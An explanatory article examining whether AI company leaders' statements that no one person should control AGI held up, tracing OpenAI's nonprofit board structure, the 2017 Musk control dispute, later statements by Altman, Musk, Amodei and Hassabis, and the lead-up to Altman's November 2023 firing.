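# Lab leaders' claims that no individual should control AGI, tested by the 2023 OpenAI board crisis

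## How was OpenAI meant to keep any one person from controlling AGI?

OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a charity with the stated aim of making artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefit everyone. Its leaders often cited its legal structure as a reason to trust it with that work. In June 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive, told a Bloomberg technology conference that no one person should be trusted with AI this powerful, then said of his own position, "The board can fire me. I think that's important." Fast Company Middle East's *Sam Altman* has the full remark. The board fired him on 17 November 2023, but within five days he was chief executive again, with a largely new board.

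Altman was legally correct that the directors could fire him, and they did. Why they had that authority, and how far it extended, depends on what people mean by controlling AGI and on some unusual features of OpenAI's founding documents.

### What it would mean to control AGI

AGI is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual or economically valuable work, though definitions vary. OpenAI's Charter, its published statement of principles, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The open letter Not for Private Gain (2025), from legal scholars, nonprofit groups and former OpenAI employees, starts from that definition. The definition had some legal force because OpenAI's board alone decided when a system met it, and Microsoft, the company's largest investor, had no licence to such a system. The board had not declared that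 any system was AGI by November 2023, so the crisis that month was a struggle over a company still trying to build it.

An executive's power is ordinarily limited because other people have to carry out the orders. Engineers can refuse, lawyers can object, and a whole department can quit. AGI would by definition be able to do most of the work those people do, so a person who controlled it would need their consent much less. The possible rewards are also far larger. Not for Private Gain quotes Altman as saying in 2020 that a successful developer might "capture the light cone of all future value in the universe" (roughly, everything anyone could ever reach), and that one group of investors should not have that. OpenAI itself warned that AGI could lead to misuse, drastic accidents and social disruption.

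Much of this is open to doubt, since rivals might have comparable systems and software still runs on chips, electricity and buildings that other people own. But the case for being able to remove the person in charge holds even if the extreme outcome is unlikely, as long as there is a real chance of it and the mistake might be impossible to undo.

"Control" also runs together at least three different things:

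- deciding what the company builds and releases, which is the normal business of a chief executive under a board;
- commanding the system itself, meaning whose instructions it follows and who holds the passwords and the files that make up the model;
- being impossible to dismiss.

A person can have one kind of control without another. An engineer with the right access could command a system while having no say over company policy, and a founder whom nobody can fire may never touch the model. Altman's remark about the board was about dismissal. The power to dismiss also gives a board some influence over release decisions, since a chief executive who wants to keep the job has to listen. It gives the board influence over the system itself only if dismissal also ends the person's access, and does so soon enough.

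In *Testimony of Sam Altman before the US Senate* (May 2023), Altman said that OpenAI's "unusual structure" kept it focused on its long-term mission, and he listed the structure's provisions. One gave the nonprofit authority over AGI by reserving AGI technologies "for the Nonprofit to govern", but none of the provisions dealt with who would actually be able to give those technologies instructions.

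### How a chief executive normally loses the job

Removal power is the legal right of a board, trust, shareholder or court to dismiss a company's chief executive or directors. In an ordinary company, the board can remove the chief executive by majority vote, and the shareholders can remove the board. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) explains that the most important shareholders in startups are usually venture capital firms, which insist on board seats when they invest. These firms often have most of the votes as well, and through the board they take part in hiring and firing senior managers.

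So someone can discipline a board that keeps a bad chief executive or fires a good one. That discipline serves the owners' financial interests, which are not the same as public safety, but directors know they are subject to it.

Super-voting shares, which carry extra votes, undermine this arrangement. Founders sometimes keep them when they sell ordinary shares to others. If a founder owns 15 of a company's 100 shares and each of those 15 carries ten votes, the founder has 150 votes against everyone else's 85, or about 64 percent. At ten votes a share, anything above one eleventh of the equity is enough for a majority. The directors may still be able to fire the founder as chief executive, but the founder can vote them out and appoint directors who will reverse the decision. Altman told the same Bloomberg audience that he had no such shares.

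That was true, though at OpenAI it could hardly have been otherwise. The charity at the top had no shares of any kind.

### OpenAI's structure from 2019 to 2023

The charity's founding papers are public because it had to file them with California's attorney general, as part of OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017). The certificate of incorporation provides for no capital stock and rules out "the private gain of any person". Under the bylaws, which took effect in January 2016, the directors were the corporation's only members, and only members could elect or remove directors or change the bylaws, so the directors chose one another. The chief executive served "at the pleasure of the Board", which could remove any officer with or without cause, subject to any employment contract. Any two directors could call a special meeting with 48 hours' notice.

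The wording of these rules may have changed by 2023. The 2016 text allowed at most seven directors, and by March 2019 OpenAI had eight, so the directors must have amended it at least once. But the board still chose its own members. The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say*, from the time of the crisis, describes a board that could add or remove members by majority vote and calls it "answerable only to itself".

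In March 2019 OpenAI (2019) announced that it would need billions of dollars for computing power and staff, more than it expected to raise as a pure nonprofit, and that it was creating a "capped-profit" company under the nonprofit. Investors and employees could own stakes in this company, but their returns were capped. The first investors could receive at most 100 times the money they put in, so $1 million could return up to $100 million, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. A speaker in STVP's *Corporate structure for AI companies* (2024), a Stanford talk, compares such a stake to a bond, because the company owes nothing more once it has paid the stake out.

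The ceiling was a high one. Rose Chan Loui, who directs a centre on nonprofits at UCLA's law school, told the podcaster Rob Wiblin in 2024 that Microsoft's cap was also 100 times its investment, which on $10 billion comes to $1 trillion. As a limit on who would profit from AGI, then, the cap would have mattered only if OpenAI succeeded on a scale no company had reached. (That is the case its designers had in mind.)

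OpenAI's charity controlled a management company, which controlled a partnership, which controlled the operating company that Microsoft invested in. The charity's directors (the nonprofit board in this account) therefore controlled all of these entities. Every investor and employee signed papers accepting that the Charter came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake", as OpenAI put it. The operating company also advised investors, in an agreement Chan Loui quotes, to see their money "in the spirit of a donation".

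By November 2023, Microsoft had committed $13 billion to OpenAI under these terms but had no seat on the board, and neither Microsoft nor OpenAI's venture capital investors could vote out a director, as Confino (2023) reported during the crisis in *OpenAI’s ‘unusual’ board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission*. Fan and Nguyen note that a lead investor would normally have insisted on a seat.

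The directors owed their duty to the mission. The Charter names humanity as the object of their "primary fiduciary duty", a legal obligation to act in someone else's interest. Humanity cannot vote or sue, so the attorneys general of Delaware, where the charity is incorporated, and California, where it has its assets, could enforce the duty on the public's behalf. This slightly qualifies The Economist's phrase, because the board did answer to someone. But an attorney general goes to court over the misuse of a charity, which is slow and poorly suited to a dispute about whether a chief executive should stay, so nobody had day-to-day authority over the directors.

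In November 2023 the board had six members, according to the BBC's *How OpenAI created the perfect conditions for chaos*. Three were OpenAI executives: Altman, the president Greg Brockman, who chaired the board, and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The others, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, did not work there. Four votes made a majority. Although the board had broad legal power, if all six voted and Altman and Brockman were opposed, dismissing Altman required the votes of all four remaining directors, including Sutskever, who reported to him.

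The structure also tried to limit the influence of money on the board. Only a minority of directors could hold a stake in the capped-profit company, and only directors without one could vote on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict. Altman held no direct equity, which he attributed at the June 2023 conference to already having "enough money" (Robison, 2023).

Holding no equity in the capped-profit company gave Altman less reason to favour profit, but it did not reduce his power, because equity carried no vote over the charity's board. He also had a small indirect interest in OpenAI through a fund of Y Combinator, the startup investor he used to run. He confirmed in court in May 2026 that he still had it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. The Star's *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake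 in companies* (2026) reported that a document shown at the same trial put his stakes in nine companies that had done business with OpenAI at more than $2 billion. Those values are from the end of 2025, so they are weak evidence of what he held two years earlier. They do support Chan Loui's complaint that OpenAI counted a director as "independent" merely for having no equity in OpenAI, a test that even its chief executive could pass.

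This structure was in force when the board fired Altman. In October 2025, OpenAI replaced it with a foundation that controls a public benefit corporation (OpenAI, *Our structure*).

### Formal control, practical control and a fair test

In 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board had more formal power than almost any corporate board. No shareholder could replace it, no founder could outvote it, and it could dismiss the chief executive without cause. These powers gave it formal control, meaning authority that comes from law, bylaws or contracts. Practical control is the ability to get a decision carried out and keep it in force when others resist.

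Suppose an orchestra's trustees dismiss the conductor by a valid vote. The players refuse to rehearse under anyone else, and the concert hall's owner offers to let the conductor perform there and to pay the players. The trustees still own the orchestra's name, music library and bank account, but if they have no other players or hall, they will probably take the conductor back. The trustees had full formal control throughout, but the players and the hall's owner had practical control over this decision.

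During the crisis, some observers questioned how much power the board's formal authority gave it. The Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine, quoted in Fortune (2023), pointed out that the board had all the governance rights and the investors had the money, and asked what the point of controlling OpenAI would be if everyone left. Jeremy Kahn argued in Fortune (2023) that OpenAI had in effect handed control to Microsoft by relying on it for most of its cash and computing power, even though no document gave Microsoft that control. The nonprofit had little money of its own to offset Microsoft's influence. Chan Loui found that it held about $19 million in assets in 2022, while the business beneath it had a reported value of $80 billion by the time of the firing.

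A fair test of whether a board can remove a chief executive in practice requires that the board try to do so, that the chief executive or people who can withhold something the company needs resist, and that we see whether the decision stands. Good behavior under a power that has never been used is little evidence that the power works, because the chief executive may fear dismissal or may have had no occasion to behave badly. An uncontested dismissal is only slightly better evidence. Chief executives often go quietly, and in those cases the board needs only formal control.

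A dismissal should count as having stood if the directors negotiate an equivalent result. If they take a chief executive back but get most of what they wanted from the dismissal, such as a chair the chief executive did not choose and firm limits on the conduct they objected to, their power to dismiss has largely succeeded. If they give up the dismissal and get little of what they wanted from it, the power has failed, even if both sides announce the outcome amicably. Cases in between are a matter of judgement, and November 2023 may well be one of them. It certainly meets the other two conditions, since the board acted and met immediate resistance.

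The test does not cover whether the directors were right to act. If a board dismisses a good chief executive for poor reasons, people may be glad that someone could stop it. But whoever can stop that dismissal can usually stop a justified one too.

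## What have the heads of AI companies said about who should be able to remove or overrule them?

OpenAI's founders argued about one-person control in 2017, six years before Altman told a conference that his board could fire him. They fell out over how much power to give Elon Musk, a co-founder who also ran Tesla and SpaceX and was the charity's largest donor. Much of the argument was in emails, which Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI made public. The emails are a useful check on the founders' later statements because the founders did not write them for the public.

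### The 2017 dispute over control of OpenAI

In November 2015, before OpenAI launched, Altman emailed Musk a plan for a board made up of the two of them, Sutskever and two outsiders. The bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might compromise humanity's safety, and researchers' employment contracts would refer to this rule. The plan did not cover dismissing anyone. OpenAI (2024) published the email in reply to one of Musk's court filings.

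By the summer of 2017 the founders thought they would need far more computing power than they had first expected. Sutskever estimated in July that the hardware for AGI would cost less than $10 billion, still a vast sum for an organisation of 55 people. Musk agreed that OpenAI should create a for-profit company. He also wanted to own most of it and run it.

According to CTV News, Altman later testified that Musk first asked for 90 percent of the equity and then lowered his demand, but never below a majority. A text message from 4 September 2017 supports the claim about a majority, describing Musk as "fairly non-negotiable" on a stake of 50 to 60 percent. OpenAI attributes the message to Shivon Zilis, who carried messages between Musk and the founders, while *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of the correspondence, attributes it to Brockman. The message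 is stronger evidence if Zilis wrote it, because she was close to Musk.

Musk and OpenAI give different reasons for his demand. Musk thought his equity should reflect his position as OpenAI's biggest backer, according to Bloomberg Government. OpenAI recalls in *The truth Elon left out* (2026) that Musk said he needed full control because he had been "burned" without it before.

On 28 August, Zilis sent Musk a summary of what Brockman and Sutskever still wanted to settle. Their one non-negotiable point seemed to be "an ironclad agreement" that no one person would have absolute control of AGI. Zilis thought they would accept near-full control by Musk for two or three years if he gave the company five to ten hours a week and the agreement guaranteed that power would spread out afterwards. For those first years, they wanted an emergency override that would apply if everyone else disagreed with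 him about the company's direction. Musk replied seven minutes later that this was "very annoying" and that Zilis should encourage them to go and start a company.

Two weeks later Musk sent Sutskever a plan for the board. Musk would appoint four directors, and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would hold three seats elected by the common shareholders. Musk would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but he wrote that this would change quickly as the board grew to twelve members, or more probably sixteen. On a board of sixteen, his four directors would have a quarter of the votes, which he called his minimum comfort level. The founders would control only seven of the sixteen seats, and Musk accepted that if all the other directors were truly against them, "we should probably lose".

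That is a real commitment to being overruled, but it depended on the board growing. A new director could join only if all but one of the existing directors agreed. On a board of seven, any two directors could keep a newcomer out, and Musk would have appointed four. As long as his appointees stayed loyal, he could have kept his majority indefinitely, and the email set no date for giving it up. Removing a director required the same level of agreement, so the founders would also have been hard to remove. Musk described the plan as approximate and said he was very tired when he wrote it, so it would be unfair to read it as a finished legal draft.

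The others wanted a contract because of the gap between the plan and its promised outcome. According to Bloomberg Government, Altman testified that Musk said he wanted control only in the early days but would not sign anything to that effect, which made Altman "extremely uncomfortable". A promise to give up control later is worth little if only the person who made it can enforce it. The evidence that Musk refused is mainly Altman's testimony. In the emails, the founders asked for a binding agreement and Musk reacted with irritation, which is consistent with Altman's account but doesn't quite prove it.

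On 15 September Musk's wealth manager registered a company to house the new business. It was a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Five days later Sutskever and Brockman emailed Musk and Altman under the subject line "Honest Thoughts". They told Musk that the proposed structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They wrote that he had said he did not want such control, but the negotiation had shown them how much it mattered to him. They also pointed out that he said he hated being chief executive, yet insisted on holding the job so that everyone would know who was in charge.

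Their argument did not depend on Musk having bad intentions. They expected that he might sincerely mean to give up control and then decide to keep it once the company came close to AGI. Musk had apparently told them that their ability to leave was their greatest power. They disagreed, because by that stage "the company will be much more important than any individual". (They may have been right about any one individual, but the staff of 2023 threatened to leave together.)

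The email was nearly as critical of Altman. The two senders said they had not been able to fully trust his judgement during the negotiation, and they did not understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, since his stated reasons had changed. They asked whether AGI was truly his primary motivation and how it connected to his "political goals". But they also credited him with acting as a counterweight to Musk, writing that he had "stood his ground" on long-term control of AGI while they were ready to avoid the subject. They admitted that the prospect of a financial return within a few years had kept them from pressing it.

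Musk replied within ten minutes that discussions were over and that he would stop funding OpenAI until the others firmly committed to staying. In effect, he was testing how much practical control his money gave him. It gave him some, because OpenAI had little cash, but the others found replacement funding. OpenAI credits the investor Reid Hoffman with covering salaries and running costs, and Altman testified that he and Brockman raised about $50 million from charitable donors. Musk could make it expensive to refuse him, but the others did not give in because OpenAI could function without his money.

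The founders also considered removing Musk from the nonprofit's board. "The true answer is that we want him out," Brockman wrote in his private notes that November. OpenAI says they decided against it because they thought they should keep trying to work with him, and Sutskever in particular felt removing him would be morally wrong. Brockman also wrote that day that converting to a for-profit without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt". Musk proposed folding OpenAI into Tesla, failed to persuade the others and resigned in February 2018, so the board never tested whether it could remove him against his will.

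### What Altman told the court in 2026

Musk sued in 2024, and the case reached a jury in Oakland, California, in the spring of 2026. He accused Altman and Brockman of betraying the charity's purpose and wanted the court to remove both men from their posts. On 12 May, Altman testified that he and the other founders had started OpenAI partly because they thought no single person could be left in control of AGI, even someone with good intentions. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) gives the fullest version of his answer. CTV News also quotes him as saying that AGI needed "a rigorous governance structure".

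He illustrated the danger with what he called a "particularly hair-raising moment" in the 2017 talks. His co-founders had asked Musk what would happen to his control if he died, and Musk answered that perhaps it should pass to his children. OpenAI had published a similar recollection about four months before he testified, but it came from the same side of the dispute and so doesn't independently confirm his account.

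Altman had an obvious interest in giving this testimony, because if Musk left because the others refused him control, Musk looks less like a donor whose charity other people took from him. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), OpenAI's lawyer built much of Altman's direct examination on that point. Musk instead told the jury that he was defending OpenAI's original safety mission, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026).

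The emails support Altman on the main point. Sutskever and Brockman wrote in 2017 that OpenAI's goal was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship", when no lawsuit gave them a reason to say so. Zilis's note from August describes the same principle as non-negotiable. The two people who praised Altman for standing his ground also criticised him in the same message.

But the record is more complicated than Altman's testimony. He was describing why OpenAI began in 2015, while the emails that state the principle most clearly date from 2017. They also suggest that the founders originally feared control by Demis Hassabis, who headed Google's AI lab DeepMind. Sutskever and Brockman reminded Musk that he had worried about a Hassabis dictatorship, and said that they shared the worry. They applied the same concern to a fellow founder only during the negotiation. Even then they were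 prepared to give Musk near-full control for a few years, and OpenAI acknowledges that it "came close to accepting" his terms. The founders seem to have held the principle Altman described in court, but for a while they were willing to put it at considerable risk in return for Musk's money and help.

Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, used the "Honest Thoughts" email against Altman and asked what the political goals were. Altman said he had been thinking of running for governor of California. Molo then asked whether Altman, who is chief executive of both the foundation and the business it oversees, could fire himself if he stepped out of line. Altman resisted the question for a while before answering, "I have no present intent of doing so."

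### How Altman's emphasis changed after 2023

Altman told the Bloomberg conference on 22 June 2023 that the board could fire him. He also said that the board itself would need to be democratised over time, to all of humanity, but he did not settle on how. That would have been a much bigger change than anything in OpenAI's bylaws, under which the directors chose one another.

At the same event, he said that companies training models well beyond the scale of that time should have to pass a certification process with external audits and safety tests, according to Fast Company Middle East. A certifier that can refuse a model can overrule the chief executive on that decision, but it doesn't remove him.

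Altman was less keen on shareholders having a say. Earlier that month he had ruled out taking OpenAI public soon, because a company developing superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) would probably make decisions that "public market investors would view very strangely". Shin (2023), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI won’t go public now*, presents this as a wish to keep control of the company. His two positions are compatible, since someone can reasonably prefer answering to a board with a public mission over answering to investors. But together they meant that his promise that he could be removed depended entirely on a six-member board that included him.

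That board fired him five months later. In January 2024, after returning to his job, Altman discussed the earlier remark at the World Economic Forum in Davos. "The board did that," he said. He added that he had been "super confused" at the time, "but this is the structure" (Fortune, 2024). In a podcast interview that March, he said that no one person should have total control over AGI and conceded in passing that the board's right to fire him had not worked in practice.

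Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house. It bounced off and hurt no one. Altman responded with a personal blog post in which he admitted past mistakes and compared the struggle over AI to the Ring of Power, which corrupts people who possess it in J. R. R. Tolkien's novels. He thought the attack was related to a recent critical profile of him, according to The Decoder's *Someone threw a Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home*.

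He proposed sharing the ring through individual empowerment and democratic systems. He wrote that OpenAI wanted to be "a voice and a stakeholder, but not to have all the power". PC Gamer (2026) asked why an unelected executive should be a stakeholder at all if the aim was to democratise the technology. The comparison is also loose, because nobody in Tolkien's story can safely share the ring and the heroes have to destroy it.

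Sixteen days after the attack, Altman (2026) set out five principles for OpenAI in *Our principles*. He describes the central choice as between a future in which a small group holds power over superintelligence and one in which people in general hold it. The first principle is "democratization". OpenAI's 2018 charter had concentrated on AGI benefiting everyone, and heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) found the new text more political, with less about AGI and more about the concentration of power. Altman also admitted that OpenAI had become a much greater force in the world than a few years earlier. In June, OpenAI (2026) repeated the first principle in its policy agenda and promised to resist AI's potential "to consolidate power in the hands of the few".

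Distributing AI widely does not make a chief executive removable or require them to give up much. If one company supplied water to every house in a city, everyone would have access, but customers could not dismiss the manager or stop the company from cutting someone off. An AI company with a billion users could likewise decide what its models will refuse to do, raise the price, or keep its most capable system for its own use. The Decoder made a related criticism of the April principles. Altman emphasised people's access to AGI and did not propose competing providers as the alternative to concentration, so OpenAI could remain the central supplier while describing itself as a force for decentralisation.

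Still, there is a reasonable case for the newer emphasis. If many people and organisations had systems as good as OpenAI's, it would matter much less who ran OpenAI, and a weak board would be a smaller problem. Dismissing a chief executive, by contrast, hands the same power to a successor. But the argument depends on other people having comparable systems that OpenAI cannot switch off, and access to OpenAI's own products does not give them that.

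The change is also a matter of degree. Altman was already saying in 2023 that access to the technology and its governance belonged to humanity as a whole, and in court in 2026 he still spoke of the need for governance. In 2023 he was also responding to an interviewer who asked whether he personally deserved trust, which invites an answer about being fired in a way that a statement of company principles does not. Even so, a reader of the April and June 2026 texts learns what OpenAI hopes to do with power but very little about who could take it away from Altman. This is probably partly because he could hardly have offered the board as simple reassurance again after November 2023.

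### What Musk, Amodei and Hassabis have said about their own power

Musk has given the most exact answer. In January 2024 he wrote on X that he was uncomfortable making Tesla a leader in AI and robotics unless he had about 25 percent of the votes, enough to be influential but not so much that shareholders could not overturn him. In 2017 he had called the same percentage his minimum comfort level at OpenAI. On a Tesla earnings call in October 2025 he said he worried that shareholders might oust him after he had built what he called a robot army, but also that they should be able to fire him if he went insane.

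Because many shareholders never vote, a quarter of the votes protects an executive more than it may seem to. If shareholders cast 70 percent of all votes, including Musk's 25 percent, his opponents need more than 35 of the remaining 45 percentage points, or about 78 percent of the votes cast by everyone else. So Musk accepts that others should be able to remove him, but he was asking for a larger stake to make that harder. His statements concerned Tesla and do not apply to his AI company xAI, which is now part of SpaceX.

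Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, a rival founded by seven former OpenAI leaders. In an October 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, he warned against seeing companies as unilaterally shaping the world. A year later, on the CBS programme *60 Minutes*, he said he was deeply uncomfortable with a few companies and a few people making the big decisions about AI. When the interviewer asked who had elected him and Altman, Amodei replied that no one had, and gave this as a reason for regulation. In a January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he counted AI companies among the possible sources of a dangerous seizure of power. He admitted that this was awkward for a chief executive to write, and thought how such companies govern themselves deserved scrutiny.

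These admissions are unusually direct, but in practice they mostly concern outsiders setting rules for companies. Anthropic has a trust that can elect some of its directors, who could in turn dismiss Amodei. His answer on *60 Minutes*, however, relied on the law, and a regulator that can block a product usually has no say over who runs the firm.

OpenAI's founders had worried that Hassabis might become a dictator, but he is in some ways the easiest of the four to remove. Google DeepMind belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet, which can replace him as it can any other head of a division. The same problem then arises at Alphabet, where the founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold a majority of the votes through super-voting shares. In early 2025 Hassabis argued for governing AGI through international institutions: a joint research centre modelled on CERN, the European physics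 laboratory; an inspectorate like the one for nuclear energy; and a body resembling the United Nations to decide how people use the technology. An inspectorate that could act against unsafe projects would be able to overrule him, but governments had not created any of these bodies.

### What each statement commits the speaker to

"No one person should control AGI" is a promise only if the speaker accepts a specific loss of power. The speaker can agree to be removable, which means an identifiable group can dismiss them, or to be overruled, which means someone can block or reverse their decisions while they stay in the job. Many statements make neither commitment and express only a dislike of concentrated power. They may be sincere, but nobody could use them to stop a chief executive who had changed his mind.

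Some statements are hard to classify as either opinion or acceptance of being overruled. Altman wanted to democratise the board, which would have let a far wider public remove him, but he gave no method or date, so this counts as an opinion. Amodei's call for regulation counts as accepting that others may overrule him, although how much he accepts depends on the law in question. Musk's 2017 plan also counts as acceptance, though his own appointees could have delayed the point at which he might lose a vote.

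| Speaker and date | What he said | Who could act on it |
|---|---|---|
| **Being removable** | | |
| Altman, June 2023 | The board can fire him, and he has no super-voting shares | OpenAI's nonprofit board |
| Musk, January 2024 and October 2025 | He wants about 25 percent of Tesla's votes, but shareholders should be able to overturn or fire him | Tesla's shareholders, against a large block of votes |
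| **Being overruled on a decision** | | |
| Altman, November 2015 | Releasing technology that may endanger humanity should need the board's consent | The proposed five-member board |
| Musk, September 2017 | The founders should probably lose if all the other directors oppose them | A sixteen-member board, once it existed |
| Altman, June 2023 | Much larger models should need certification, audits and safety tests | A certifying body, if governments created one |
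| Hassabis, early 2025 | International bodies should monitor unsafe projects and guide how people use AGI | New institutions, if governments created them |
| Amodei, November 2025 | Nobody elected him or Altman, which is a reason for regulation | Legislators and regulators |
| **Only disliking concentrated power** | | |
| Altman, June 2023 | The board should become democratic over time | Nobody he specified |
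| Amodei, January 2026 | AI companies are themselves a risk, and their governance deserves scrutiny | Nobody he specified |
| Altman, April 2026 | OpenAI should not have all the power, and people in general should share in AI | Nobody he specified |
| Altman, May 2026 | No one person should control AGI, which needs rigorous governance | Nobody he specified |

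## How was Altman fired and reinstated in November 2023?

In June 2023, Altman told the Bloomberg conference that his board could fire him. The board was shrinking at the time, from nine directors at the start of the year to six by the autumn. Before those departures, the board had the legal power to fire him, but the directors who doubted him did not have enough votes to do it.

### A board of six that could not agree on a seventh

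The three who left all had commitments elsewhere. Reid Hoffman, an investor who had helped fund OpenAI after Musk stopped, had co-founded a rival lab called Inflection. Shivon Zilis, Musk's go-between in 2017, texted a friend that she had to resign because of Musk's AI effort, according to ABC7 Bay Area's *Musk v. Altman live updates*. Will Hurd, a former Republican congressman, was running for president.

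That left Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, and three directors from outside the company: Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, strategy director at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre in Washington.

The four directors who eventually voted against Altman were a majority on a board of six, but on a board of nine they would have needed a fifth vote from Hoffman, Zilis or Hurd. In a sworn deposition in October 2025, which the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* reproduces in part, Sutskever said he had considered removing Altman for "at least a year". He rejected the word "planning" because removal was not feasible for most of that time. He was waiting for a board on which the majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam".

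The directors spent much of 2023 trying to fill the empty seats. They considered four well-known AI safety researchers: Dan Hendrycks, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt and Ajeya Cotra. Altman generally preferred people with a background in commercial startups. In deposition extracts published in Heath (2026), *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*, Toner agreed under questioning that Altman had dragged his feet and contributed to a deadlock. D'Angelo interviewed one of Altman's candidates, the former Salesforce executive Bret Taylor. McCauley recalled, rather hesitantly, that Taylor himself had raised his long acquaintance with Altman as a possible conflict.

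Chief executives of fast-growing companies commonly want directors who know business. But the new seats would also have changed who could win a vote. With two more allies, Altman could have tied four to four with the directors who later dismissed him.

Toner described two other episodes that made her doubt Altman wanted an independent board. In one, he proposed giving several hundred thousand dollars of his own money to Hurd's campaign while he still expected Hurd to return as a director. Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo objected, and Altman dropped the idea.

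The other episode began in April 2023, when Altman emailed the board that D'Angelo's conflict of interest had grown too large and that D'Angelo seemed to need to step down. Quora's product Poe lets people use language models from OpenAI and its competitors. The directors had already agreed that none of them could be closely involved with a company training its own advanced models, but Quora did not train any. When Toner replied that D'Angelo was within the rule, Brockman gave a different reason, which was that having a customer as a director was causing communication problems inside OpenAI. Toner persuaded Altman to speak to D'Angelo before going further, and the matter seemed resolved. She later learned that Altman had told D'Angelo only that he disliked Poe's use of Anthropic's models.

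In her reading, Altman and Brockman were looking for an excuse, because D'Angelo had started to take oversight more seriously. But Brockman's complaint had some basis, since a director who buys the company's product and offers it alongside rivals' products is in an awkward position.

### The attempt to remove Helen Toner

In October 2023 Toner published a paper that criticised OpenAI and praised Anthropic. Sutskever thought this was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a sitting director. He discussed her removal with Altman and, at least at one point, supported it.

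Removing a director took four of the six votes. If Brockman sided with Altman and Sutskever held to his view, the three needed only one more vote, from McCauley or D'Angelo. McCauley testified that Altman then misrepresented her as saying that Toner should obviously leave. Any director who believed this would have counted McCauley as the fourth vote.

If Toner had left the board, her colleagues could still have dismissed Altman, because Sutskever, D'Angelo and McCauley would have been three of the five remaining directors. But if someone loyal to Altman had replaced her, a motion to dismiss him would have tied at three to three and failed. His critics had exactly the four votes they needed, and they had reason to think they might soon lose that majority.

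Sutskever, who had recently been willing to see Toner go, began the discussions about dismissing Altman. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026) reported from the courtroom that Toner testified Sutskever had contacted her with serious concerns about Altman.

### What the directors held against Altman

Most of the detailed evidence comes from Musk's lawsuit, which he lost in May 2026. The judge accepted the advisory jury's verdict and dismissed his claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. Musk had argued that OpenAI betrayed its charitable purpose, so the verdict did not settle whether Altman had lied to his directors.

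On the first page of his 52-page document, Sutskever accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of undermining his executives and setting them against one another. He also wrote that Altman had created an environment "not conducive to the development of safe artificial general intelligence", according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v Altman day 9 Microsoft OpenAI witnesses defend evolving partnership* (2026). In the deposition, he said he thought termination was the appropriate action.

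According to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), Sutskever collected evidence for about a year, but in the deposition, the year refers to how long he had been considering Altman's removal. He wrote the document only after one or more of the independent directors, most likely D'Angelo, asked him for screenshots. He sent it to D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner as a disappearing email and kept it from Altman because he thought Altman "would just find a way to make [the discussions] disappear". He sent the board a similar memo about Brockman.

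Sutskever had little financial reason to exaggerate in court. He still owned a stake in OpenAI, which he put at about $7 billion at the trial, and he thought OpenAI was probably paying his lawyers. But his document had a serious weakness, because most or all of its screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and he did not check her information with the other people involved. For instance, he wrote that Altman had been pushed out of Y Combinator for similar behaviour. He had heard this from Murati, who was relating a conversation with another executive, Brad Lightcap, and he never asked Lightcap about it. When OpenAI's lawyer asked why he had not spoken to the people he named, he answered, "It didn't occur to me." He said he had since learned the importance of first-hand knowledge in such matters, but had not learned any facts that changed his view.

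The directors talked to Murati, and Toner said those conversations were a significant factor in the decision. In her recorded testimony, Murati said that Altman told one person one thing and another the opposite, undermined her in her job and was sometimes deceptive.

Murati said her complaint was not about safety but "about Sam [Altman] creating chaos," according to a Business Insider report reproduced in Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) also identifies Altman as the person she was describing. She made a similar complaint about him in a document she wrote in September 2022 and apparently gave to him, which said that "constant panic" about projects and people was generating "chaos and churn".

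Toner saw the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 as an early warning. She testified that she learned of it from screenshots on Twitter. She was not surprised, because she was used to the board not being well informed, but it led her to think Altman was not motivated to help the directors oversee him. Zilis, still a director at the time, said the whole board had "voiced extreme concern" about getting no notice. Zilis has four children with Musk and works for one of his companies, so her evidence would carry less weight if Toner had not said much the same.

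The board also found out by accident that Altman owned the OpenAI Startup Fund. At a dinner, some founders and investors asked D'Angelo how the fund worked and whether it created conflicts with OpenAI's own investors. He emailed the board to find out, and the directors learned of Altman's ownership from the replies. OpenAI was contributing engineering time to companies the fund had invested in, and Altman was a director who supposedly had no financial interest in OpenAI. Toner objected both to the arrangement and to Altman not having disclosed it.

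Three further complaints concerned the safety board, an internal body that was supposed to review models before release. McCauley confirmed that each of them contributed to the decision:

- Altman told the directors that the safety board had approved all three of a set of enhancements to GPT-4, OpenAI's most capable model at the time.
- He did not tell them that a test of GPT-4 had gone ahead in India without the safety board's review.
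- He said that OpenAI's legal department had told him a newer model, GPT-4 Turbo, did not need review, and McCauley said this was untrue.

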